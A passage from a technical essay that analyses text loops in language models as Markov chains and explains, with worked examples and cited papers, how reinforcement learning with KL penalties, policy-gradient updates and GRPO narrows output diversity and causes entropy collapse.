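*Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) states the bound in this form. It takes the largest value over all sets with weight at most one half, so a single set that is hard to leave is enough to make mixing slow.

The simplest example has only two states, "ordinary text" and "loop". At each step, ordinary text turns into a loop with probability a, and a loop turns back into ordinary text with probability b. If the chance of being in the loop is p now, one step later it is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. Setting the two equal gives the long-run share of time in the loop, a/(a + b). Starting from p₀, the chance of being in the loop after t steps is

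a/(a + b) + (p₀ − a/(a + b)) × (1 − a − b)^t.

The factor 1 − a − b is the chain's second eigenvalue. In general, a chain approaches its stationary distribution geometrically, at a rate set by its second eigenvalue (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*).

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, an ordinary stretch lasts 1,000 steps on average and a loop lasts 100, so the chain spends 1/11 of its time, or about 9%, looping. The bottleneck ratio of the loop is b, so the mixing time is at least 1/(4 × 0.01) = 25 steps, and its exact value is 117 steps.

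The two-state chain assumes the same escape probability, b, at every step of a loop. If escape becomes less likely with each repetition, a single "loop" state is not enough, because the next step also depends on how long the loop has lasted. A constant b then underestimates how much longer the oldest loops will continue.

### Why fast mixing can be a bad sign

A chain can mix quickly and still spend almost all its time looping, so mixing time doesn't measure how stuck a model is. In the two-state chain with a = 0.2 and b = 0.001, ordinary text lasts five steps on average before the chain enters the loop, and the loop lasts a thousand on average. This chain spends 99.5% of its time looping, yet it mixes in seven steps because it quickly ends up in the loop wherever it starts. The bottleneck bound doesn't apply to the loop here, since the loop has more than half the stationary probability.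 Applied to ordinary text, whose bottleneck ratio is a, the bound only shows that the mixing time is at least 1.25 steps.

A single global attractor, like the wedding party in the earlier model, works in the same way. Every prompt soon leads to the same subject, so the text quickly stops depending on its prompt and converges to a poor distribution.

A model with a separate attractor for each prompt, as Janus reported for text-davinci-002, mixes slowly instead. Suppose there are two templates, one for questions about bugs and one for random numbers, and the text switches between them with a probability of one in a million per token. Each template has half the weight, so the bottleneck bound gives a mixing time of at least 250,000 tokens, and the exact value is about 347,000. But a model that answers the user's question also mixes slowly, so the mixing time doesn't distinguish keeping to the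 subject from being unable to leave a template. If someone asks for a history of the bicycle, the answer should still depend on the prompt, and be about bicycles, 2,000 tokens later.

The mixing time also doesn't measure how often a loop occurs. In the two-state chain with a = 10^−9 and b = 10^−4, the chain spends 0.001% of its time in the loop. The mixing time is still at least 2,500 steps, because it depends on the worst starting point, however rarely the chain starts there.

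The chain mixes fastest as the temperature goes to infinity. Every token then becomes equally probable, and after K tokens the window contains only gibberish, with no trace of the prompt. Convergence speed is therefore of little use without also examining what the chain converges to and whether users would want it.

### Where the theory runs out

At the scale of a real model, the convergence bound of Zekri and colleagues is too weak to be informative. From any window, the probabilities of the T^K possible full windows K steps later sum to one, so the smallest of them, ε, is at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3, ε is at most 10^−9628, and the bound barely tightens until the model has produced roughly 10^9628 windows of text. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound with ε set to one in a million, which no model of this size can reach.

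A weak bound doesn't mean that the prompt's effects fade slowly. In a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, no trace of the prompt remains after K tokens, but ε is exactly 1/T^K, so the bound doesn't show this. For the same reason, the toy model's 300 steps at temperature 1 can't be scaled up to an estimate for a large model.

The bottleneck bound is sharper, but it requires the stationary weights of sets of windows, which nobody can compute for 10^9628 states. Researchers can still measure the escape probability of one particular loop. While the text stays in the loop, they know every future context, so a single pass of the model over the repeated text gives all the factors in the survival product. Chen and Wang compared the formula with sampling. The formula gave a survival probability of 0.786, and sampling gave 0.789, with an uncertainty of 0.013. This calculation seems to be the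 part of the theory that carries over best to real models.

If an agent has external memory, the window is no longer the whole state. For example, a greedy agent might keep a counter in a file, add one after each failed attempt, and give up at 20. The window may look the same at the start of every attempt, but the counter changes, so the loop ends after the twentieth failure. If the file has a maximum size, the window and the file together still have finitely many states, so the repeated-state argument applies to the pair. If the file can grow without limit, no combined state has to recur.

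Outside inputs also complicate the Markov chain model. Pakniyat models a tool call as a pause in generation followed by a jump, when the tool's output enters the context window and moves the chain to a state the model did not generate. If the output depends only on the request, or on the request and randomness with a fixed distribution, the model and the tool together still form a Markov chain with constant transition probabilities.

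If a website fails at noon and recovers at one o'clock, the transition probabilities change with the time of day. The chain may then have no stationary distribution to approach, and an agent's chance of escape depends on the time as well as on its context window.

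## Why optimising a reward narrows what a model says

The Markov chain analysis assumed that the model's weights were fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which changes the probability of the tokens that lead out of a loop or a template. It can narrow a policy in two ways. The objective may be highest for a narrow policy, so even perfect training would produce one. Or the updates may favour outputs that are already common, and narrow the policy more than the objective requires.

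### The policy with the highest objective

Without a penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring output, however small its lead. If wedding stories score 0.91 and all other stories score 0.90, moving probability from other stories to wedding stories raises the average reward.

Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent this narrowing. Even if the policy had tried every possible text and the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the objective would still be highest for a policy that always produced the single best text.

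With a KL penalty, the best policy is instead the reference model reweighted by e^(reward/β). To see why, consider moving a little probability from one output to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the reward gained must exactly match the extra penalty. This means that

R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value for every output y, where R(y) is the output's reward, π(y) its probability under the policy and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β), times a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

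The rescaling constant cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to work out how varied the best policy can be. Suppose the reference model is a million times more likely to write ending B than ending A, but A's reward is 0.2 higher and β is 0.01. The reward factor is e^(0.2/0.01) = e^20, or about 485 million, so the best policy is about 485 times as likely to write A as B. If these were the only two endings, A would appear in 99.8% of stories.

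The reversal occurs because the KL penalty is proportional to β. A policy that always writes A has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, from the reference model. At β = 0.01 its penalty is 0.138, which is less than the 0.2 gained in reward. At β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.276, and the best policy writes A only about 2% of the time. The two endings are equally likely at β = 0.2/13.8, or about 0.0145. A modest change in β can therefore change which ending dominates.

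GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of switch in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. They point out that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output more than 10^43 times as likely as another with the same reference probability. No finite training run reaches that ratio, but the updates push the policy towards it.

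The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and some developers penalise KL(reference, policy) instead of KL(policy, reference), hoping to keep more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the best policy under this penalty, and that policy can be just as narrow. In the example with two endings and β = 0.01, the rare ending A would still get about 95% of the probability.

### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's bias

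An automatic checker typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The reward difference between two correct answers is therefore zero, which makes the exponential factor 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the best policy as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that this holds for every value of β.

Suppose a reference model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 2%, and gets it wrong in the other 68%. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses A 93.7% of the time and B 6.2%, and is wrong in about 0.01% of attempts. Reducing β to 0.01 removes almost all the remaining errors, but A is still 15 times as likely as B.

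GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they require a varied policy to give every high-reward output a high probability. That standard seems demanding, since training in the example triples B's probability and doesn't make the policy more biased between correct methods. If training lowers B's probability below 2%, or widens its disadvantage beyond 15 to 1, the penalised optimum can't be the cause.

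### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior, e^(reward/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In the example with two endings, the prior odds are a million to one against A, and the evidence favours A by 485 million to one.

This interpretation is exact because the penalised objective equals a constant minus β × KL(π, π\*), where π\* is the posterior. Raising the objective therefore always moves π closer to π\*. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the algebra.

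Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, and either can go wrong without the other. A policy may be narrow because its target is narrow or because it approximates a broad target poorly. The researchers acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some experimental regularities, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy.

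One weakness of the analogy is that the developer chooses β. Halving β squares the evidence factor, as if one observation had been counted twice. With a small β, the reward therefore counts as extremely strong evidence, whether or not it is reliable. At β = 0, the default in Cui and colleagues' runs on reasoning, the prior no longer constrains the policy at all.

### How an update changes entropy

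The best policy doesn't depend on the route that training takes, but the policy a run produces may depend on it heavily if the run stops early or has no penalty. Cui and colleagues give a formula for how much entropy a single update removes.

Let pᵢ be the probability of token i, and let zᵢ be the score that the softmax function turns into that probability. If an update changes each score by a small amount δzᵢ, then pᵢ changes by about pᵢ(δzᵢ − m), where m is the average of the score changes, weighted by the probabilities. Substituting this into the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, gives

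change in entropy ≈ −Σ pᵢ(δzᵢ − m) ln pᵢ = −Cov(ln p, δz).

If the scores of already probable tokens rise most, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the scores of rare tokens rise most, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

Plain policy gradient, the basic method on which most others build, follows the slope of the expected reward. The slope with respect to zᵢ is pᵢAᵢ, where the advantage Aᵢ is token i's reward minus the average reward. With a learning rate of η, the formula becomes

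change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln p, pA).

For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.898. The table gives the score changes, divided by η, when only the most likely token gets a reward of 1 and when only the least likely token does.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ln p | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Change if only A earns 1 | +0.24 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
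| Change if only C earns 1 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

When A earns the reward, the covariance is 0.081, so an update with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy to about 0.890. When C earns it, the covariance is −0.024 and the entropy rises to about 0.900. This increase is smaller than the decrease for A because plain policy gradient multiplies C's large advantage by its small probability. The increase is also temporary, because if C keeps earning the only reward, it eventually becomes the most common token and entropy then falls towards zero.

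A model that is already fairly good at a task tends to give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so its updates look more like the first case. Cui and colleagues tested the formula while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier prompts. Its curve was similar in shape to that of the rate at which entropy fell. Much closer agreement could not be expected, because the derivation assumes small steps and a separate adjustable score for every action, whereas the weights of a real network affect many outputs at once.

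### Common outputs gain more from the same reward

Now suppose tokens A and B both earn 1 and only C earns 0. A and B have the same advantage, 0.1, but A's score rises by 0.06η and B's by 0.03η, because A is twice as probable. A's lead over B therefore grows even though both earn the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule. For any two outcomes i and j, plain policy gradient with very small steps changes their log-ratio at the rate

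d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

By the time this rule has reduced C to 1% in the example, A has risen to about 79% and B has dropped to about 20%. The ratio of A to B has doubled from 2 to 4, and it keeps growing, ever more slowly, as C disappears. The penalised optimum would have kept it at 2. This narrowing comes entirely from the updates, not from the reward.

Sinha and colleagues go beyond what their theorem supports when they describe the collapse as inevitable and exponential. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so the collapse requires at least one worse outcome. Advantages also shrink as the policy improves, which slows the growth of the ratio of A to B. The rule is meant to hold for any KL penalty, but adding a penalty changes the objective, so the updates also pull the ratio back towards its value in the reference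 model.

The paper's abstract also gives a different rule, in which the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. This rule holds for natural policy gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. Its exact update changes each score by ηAᵢ, without the factor pᵢ, so the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs stays the same. Whether common outputs gain an extra advantage therefore depends on the algorithm.

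Sinha and colleagues also tested a policy on a grid with two goals that gave the same reward, with 35 paths to goal A and 7 to goal B. The policy, trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus, found both goals early but eventually reached A in nearly 100% of samples. An entropy bonus on whole paths is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a model that picks paths uniformly, so the optimal policy would still reach B in 7 of 42 samples, or 17%. The actual bonus may have worked differently, since such bonuses usually apply to each step separately. Still, the loss of B is much larger than the difference in the number of paths can explain.

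*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Einhorn, makes a related argument about the baseline, the value that an algorithm subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a predecessor of GRPO, uses a learned estimate of the average reward as its baseline. The paper gives the example of a choice between "wedding", with a reward of 1, and "party", with a reward of 0.5. The policy starts at 50% for each, the baseline starts at 0, and after each attempt the baseline is set to the latest reward.

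The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73%. A "party" then has an advantage of −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%, and the baseline drops to 0.5. The next "wedding" again does better than expected, which raises its probability to 88%. The same reward can push the score for "wedding" up without limit. Turner would prefer each reward to have a finite total effect, and proposed a baseline that depends on the action taken.

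One commenter replied that the swings come from a badly estimated baseline and don't cause mode collapse. This seems right about the mechanism, but Turner's problem remains even with a perfectly accurate baseline, because "wedding" still has a positive advantage as long as "party" has any probability. Its score therefore still grows without limit, only more slowly. Another commenter questioned whether unlimited growth is bad, arguing that if the options were saving a life and committing a murder, complete collapse onto saving the life would be desirable. Turner had answered a similar objection by saying that a reward is a tool for shaping the model's decision-making and needn't indicate what is best.

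Turner later thought that RLHF contributed less to mode collapse in language models than the post had assumed, but still considered the analysis correct under its assumptions.

### Can a narrowed policy be absorbing?

A softmax policy gives every output a probability above zero. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy does too, provided the reference model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a penalised policy cannot collapse. The mathematics is correct, but a positive probability can be as small as 10^−43. In the terms used for text loops, the penalty rules out an absorbing state, but not a metastable one that outlasts any training run.

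Without a penalty, training can get stuck permanently because the policy generates its own training data. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a setting with one situation and a fixed list of actions. Each action has a fixed positive reward, and one action is best. At each step, the algorithm samples an action from the policy, observes its reward and updates the policy's scores for the actions.

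"Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization" defines an algorithm's committal rate for an action a by supposing that the algorithm keeps sampling a. The probability of sampling anything else, 1 − π(a), would then shrink over time. If it shrinks like 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite. The paper's main theorem is that an algorithm can be certain to converge to the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

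The reason is the same as for text loops. If the escape probabilities, here 1 − π(a), have a finite sum, the model has a positive chance of never escaping. The sum of 1/t^α is finite exactly when α is greater than 1.

Natural policy gradient fails this test. When it has to estimate the reward from a single sampled action, it raises that action's score by η × reward/π(a), which is at least η × reward. If it keeps sampling the same action, the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially. Suppose two actions start at 50% each, the worse one has a reward of 0.5, and η is 2. If the algorithm keeps sampling the worse action, its probability goes from 50% to 88%, 96%, 98% and so on. The product of these probabilities levels off at 0.41, which is the chance that the algorithm never tries the better action. With η = 0.2, the chance falls to about 0.2%, but it is still positive. Mei and colleagues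 prove that this method can settle on any action in the list with positive probability. They prove the same for a variant of policy gradient that rescales every update to a fixed length.

Plain policy gradient raises the sampled action's score by only η × reward × (1 − π(a)), so its steps get smaller as the action becomes more probable. The algorithm's committal rate is exactly 1. In the same example with η = 2, the escape probability falls roughly as 1/(2t). The sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, so the algorithm is certain to try the better action eventually. Mei and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient converges to the best action in probability, meaning that the chance of falling short of the optimal reward by more than any given amount goes to zero.

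This reverses the ranking that holds when every reward is known. In that case, natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast, while the error of plain policy gradient shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Mei and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, an algorithm with the same committal rate for the best action and for some worse one can't both be certain to find the best action and converge faster than 1/t.

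It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Failures with a single situation are also failures in the general setting, because that setting includes the single-situation case. The reassuring result for plain policy gradient is harder to extend to language models, because convergence can take time exponential in the number of situations, and a language model meets a new situation at almost every token. Mei and colleagues also assume noiseless rewards and a separate score for each action, and they leave open which results hold when rewards are noisy. In a network, an update on one prompt changes the probabilities on others, which could raise the probability of a lost action or lower it further.

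The baseline, which is subtracted from each reward, also matters. In the example, every sampled action gains probability because all rewards are positive and there is no baseline. Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient is certain to converge to the best action if the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, because sampling a worse action then lowers its probability. Setting this baseline requires knowing those rewards in advance. They describe natural policy gradient as the prototype for PPO, but PPO also limits the size of each update, and they don't calculate PPO's committal rate.

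### Groups of rollouts with identical rewards

A group of rollouts with identical rewards contributes nothing to a GRPO update, because each reward equals the group's average.

This happens often when a task is very easy or very hard for the policy. If each of eight independent rollouts succeeds with probability s, the chance that all eight earn the same reward is s^8 + (1 − s)^8. That is under 1% at s = 0.5, but 66% at s = 0.95 and 92% at s = 0.99 or s = 0.01. Cui and colleagues discard prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, which avoids wasted computation but can't supply the missing signal.

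When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal, so the policy neither commits further nor recovers. Suppose a policy has settled on a method that fails on some problem, and gives a working alternative a probability of 1%. A group of eight then includes the alternative 7.7% of the time. If exactly one rollout uses it and succeeds, that rollout has an advantage of 2.65, which strongly reinforces the alternative. But if the alternative has a probability of one in a million, it appears in only about one in 125,000 groups. The policy is therefore metastable, and its chance of escaping depends on how far it had narrowed before the signal disappeared.

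A rare method that is correct but no better than the common one is less likely to recover. Even when it appears, all eight rollouts earn 1, so their advantages are still zero and the reward does nothing to make the method more common again. A KL penalty applied separately from the group advantage can still pull the policy back towards the reference model.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training run that may have got stuck because the model failed so consistently that there were too few differences in reward to learn from. The run trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a method meant to slow the loss of entropy. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it stayed near zero afterwards. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from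 95.2% to 1.0%. During this period, most updates carried no signal from differences in reward. That would explain why the run didn't recover, but not what started the decline, since the model was still solving most of the problems shortly before.

### Faulty rewards and faultless ones

The reward was at fault in the wedding-party model, and the formula for the best policy shows that even a small error in the reward can have a large effect. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, applies the formula to two samples that are equally likely under the reference model, where the imperfect reward scores the worse one higher. If the scores differ by 0.01 and β = 0.001, the best policy makes the worse sample e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the better one. Among many outputs of similar quality, those with the highest scores tend to be the ones the reward model overrates most.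 Strong optimisation concentrates probability on these outputs, which a more accurate reward would prevent.

A reward with no errors can also narrow what a model says. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small transformer that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. They trained it first on examples and then by plain policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for any valid route and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but the number of different valid routes among 100 samples kept falling afterwards, until only one was left for each pair of endpoints. Continued training also reduced accuracy on new problems.

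While the model still made mistakes, common routes could become more likely relative to rare ones in the way Sinha and colleagues describe. Once every sample was correct, that effect vanished, but the narrowing continued by chance. This algorithm subtracted no baseline, so each update made the sampled route more likely. If two valid next steps have a probability of 50% each, one update with a learning rate of 1 raises whichever step the model sampled to 73%, which makes the model more likely to sample it again. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, such updates never bring the policy closer to an even split among valid steps. The process resembles genetic drift, in which one variant takes over a small population without being any fitter. GRPO would stop this drift once every rollout succeeded, because rollouts have zero advantage when their whole group earns the same reward.

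In these experiments, a KL penalty preserved more routes but lowered accuracy on the training problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty keeping the model close to the reference model, which preserves valid routes that already have high probability under the reference model but also makes it harder to learn valid routes whose probability there is too low.

Comparing a policy before and after training can help tell these causes apart. Suppose one correct method was 15 times as common as another before training. If it is still 15 times as common afterwards, the policy has inherited the reference model's bias, as GX-Chen and colleagues predict. If it is 200 times as common and both methods earned the same reward, the updates have added to that bias. If the dominant method scores higher with the reward model but people consider it worse, the cause is a flaw in the reward.

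## What training runs show when a policy collapses

The formulas for policy updates predict narrowing without a KL penalty, but not how quickly it happens in a real run. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without this penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy had occurred by step 200 of 2,400. By step 800, these figures were 94% and 93%, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

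### A curve that links accuracy to entropy

Cui and colleagues found that one formula described the runs closely:

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Entropy can't go below zero, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With illustrative values of a = 20 and b = 60 percentage points, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. Points from early in a run are enough to fit the constants, which lets a developer estimate the ceiling long before the run reaches it.

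The close fit doesn't prove that accuracy levelled off because entropy fell close to zero. Both changed quickly at first and then flattened, and any two quantities that do this trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. The model might have learned all it could from the training problems, which would make both accuracy and entropy level off. Cui and colleagues also limit the formula to runs without any intervention to keep entropy up.

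### Which uncertainty was lost

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* points to another reason for accuracy and entropy to move in opposite directions. If a share s of a model's attempts is correct, then

average entropy = s × (entropy of correct attempts) + (1 − s) × (entropy of wrong attempts).

In all 12 trained models that the paper compared, wrong attempts had higher entropy per token than correct ones, and in 10 of them the difference was statistically clear even between attempts at the same questions. Suppose correct attempts have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the average falls from 0.34 to 0.26, although neither kind of attempt has become less varied. So when a model appears to trade entropy for accuracy, part of the drop in entropy comes from making fewer wrong attempts. This can't explain a fall to near zero, because the average in the example would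 still be 0.2 if every attempt were correct. Entropy can fall that low only if correct attempts also become less varied.

The paper's main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems with six different reinforcement learning objectives. The ranking of the results by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet both of its models improved on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. One model rose from 48.6% to 61.0% and the other from 36.0% to 71.0%. A curve like Cui and colleagues' may hold for one model under one method, but it doesn't give a common scale for comparing methods.

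GTPO hurts performance when the model gets many attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one. The researchers also grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy over the groups. This number fell for every trained model, and it fell most for GTPO's models, which still kept about 85% of the original number. So a model can have token entropy near zero and still use a fair range of strategies, perhaps because a few uncertain tokens decide which strategy it follows. Models that kept more strategies tended to do better over 64 attempts, but this finding is based on only six models of one size and five of the other, each trained once.

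### Agents and the Echo Trap

All of these models answered each problem in a single response, whereas an agent often gets its reward only after several turns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks of this general kind:

- Bandit, a single choice between options with uncertain payoffs;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which some moves can't be undone;
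- Frozen Lake, a walk across a grid on which moves sometimes slip;
- WebShop, a simulated shopping site on which the agent has to find and buy a suitable product.

The agent had at most five turns, and each batch contained 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting points. On Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved the model at first, and then its performance collapsed. PPO took longer to collapse on these two tasks, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. Both algorithms succeeded on WebShop, which the researchers attribute to the model's existing knowledge of language and its high starting reward.

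Early in training on Bandit, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might suggest and what reward each might give. Later it produced nearly the same wording every time. The researchers call this an Echo Trap. Training reinforces phrases that happened to accompany a reward, and those phrases displace other reasoning. Bandit is their clearest example and the only task with a single turn, so an Echo Trap doesn't require a long interaction.

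The changes in the runs occurred in a rough order. The table gives the training steps at which *RAGEN* reports each change. The reward figures come from PPO runs.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | reaches its low near 70 | peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at 40 | collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | collapses near 10 | collapses near 10 | 110 |

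The reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards across repeated rollouts from the same starting point. The gradient norm measures how strongly a batch of rollouts pushes on the weights. Entropy declined steadily when training went well, as with GRPO on Frozen Lake, but jumped or swung erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. According to *RAGEN*, these jumps and swings often started before the reward fell.

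A shrinking spread in rewards can mean that a model is mastering a task or that it is about to collapse. If an attempt earns 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), which falls from 0.5 at s = 50% to 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. On Frozen Lake, the spread dropped while performance was close to the best possible, and a developer watching at step 40 could not have told whether the task was solved or a collapse was coming. On Sokoban, the spread gave no advance warning.

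### Fixed templates with stable entropy

Some of the same researchers later found a collapse that entropy misses altogether. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe agents whose reasoning stays varied on each input but hardly depends on which input it is. They call this template collapse and measure it with mutual information, which is how much a piece of reasoning reveals about the input that prompted it. The total entropy of the reasoning splits exactly into two parts:

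total entropy = mutual information + average entropy for a given input.

An agent that faces two puzzles equally often might pick at random from the same four stock phrases for both. Its entropy for a given puzzle is then ln 4, or 1.39, and the mutual information between puzzle and phrase is zero. If it instead picks at random from two phrases for one puzzle and two different phrases for the other, both quantities are 0.69. Someone who monitors only the usual entropy would judge the first behavior healthier, even though the agent's choice of phrase doesn't depend on the puzzle.

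To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch. One version of the measure checks how often the true prompt gives the reasoning the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its prompt passes this check 1.6% of the time. Across their experiments, one mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore a better indicator than entropy, but a correlation of +0.39 is only moderate and far from a reliable forecast.

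*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to prompts on which all rollouts earn similar rewards. On these prompts the reward contributes little to the update, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (an added reward for uncertainty) still act at full strength. Gradient measurements on six groups of prompts, sorted by reward spread, confirmed this imbalance. It is less clear that the imbalance produces templates, because a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning normally depends on the prompt. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause, since varied stock phrases earn it as well as relevant reasoning does.

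### Entropy that erupts in cycles

In other agent runs, entropy fell, rose sharply and fell again, sometimes repeatedly. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models trained on WebShop, on household tasks in a text-based world and on questions that required a search tool. Entropy first fell as the models learned to format their tool calls correctly. The sharp rises came later, often when the reward had levelled off.

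Their explanation is that correct and wrong attempts at an agent task look much alike inside the network, so an update against a wrong attempt also hits correct ones. Each attempt has a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. Suppose a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, and a wrong attempt has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8, the update changes the correct attempt's log-probability in proportion to

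(+1 × 1 × 1) + (−1 × 1 × 2 × 0.8) = −0.6.

The correct attempt becomes less likely although it earned the higher reward.

By this stage, the policy assigns most of its probability to well-formed attempts. When they lose some of that probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises, the reverse of the covariance effect that normally lowers entropy. The flatter policy produces more varied attempts, which interfere with each other less. Correct attempts recover, the rollouts become alike again, and the conditions for another eruption return.

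Li and colleagues checked part of this on one eruption in WebShop. Just before it, the gradients of attempts with negative advantages aligned more strongly with the rest of their group than those of attempts with positive advantages did. Just after it, this pattern had largely disappeared. The timing fits the explanation, though a single event can't rule out other explanations. When Verma was developing a search agent, the first version's entropy collapsed, and the next two versions overcorrected until it exploded. Changes to the training settings can evidently produce a rise too.

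The eruptions also complicate the link between collapsed weights and looping text, because the share of sentences repeated within a response rose when entropy was high. Some of this repetition remained after entropy fell. A response that repeats itself but still reaches the right answer earns the full reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the answer. In the worst case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on WebShop, the reward was zero after an eruption.

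### A rising score with failing behaviour

A developer who watches only held-out accuracy can also miss a collapse. In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an AI agent analyses training runs and proposes changes to them. One of its runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in software projects. Between steps 75 and 125, the share of held-out attempts that passed hidden tests rose from 29.71% to 33.28%, while the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. By then 61% of attempts took more than 70 turns, compared with 8% at the start.

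A filter flagged 23 attempts as degenerate at step 0 and 194 at step 125. The criteria covered attempts that ended within three turns without editing any code, attempts of any length that edited nothing and earned no reward for correctness, and attempts that lasted more than 60 turns and earned no such reward. Chen and colleagues call the last group an Echo Trap, which their filter identifies by length and failure, whereas *RAGEN* used the term for repeated wording.

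The two trends are compatible because a model can solve slightly more problems while spending far longer on those it fails. The higher held-out score represents only about 22 more successes in 616 attempts, eight at each of 77 problems. The training reward was the better warning sign here, falling from 0.59 to 0.45 over the run.

### Checkers and learned rewards

Most of these runs used rewards computed by programs, but the wedding-party model and the over-optimised summariser used learned reward models. This probably affects how far a collapse can go. With a checker that gives only 0 or 1, a group of rollouts stops contributing to the update once all of them succeed. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.52 and 0.50 therefore become advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a pass and a fail.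 Training can keep narrowing the policy based on differences that are mostly noise in the reward model.

The choice of algorithm also matters. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a method that compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this method, the same two responses get advantages of only +0.02 and −0.02.

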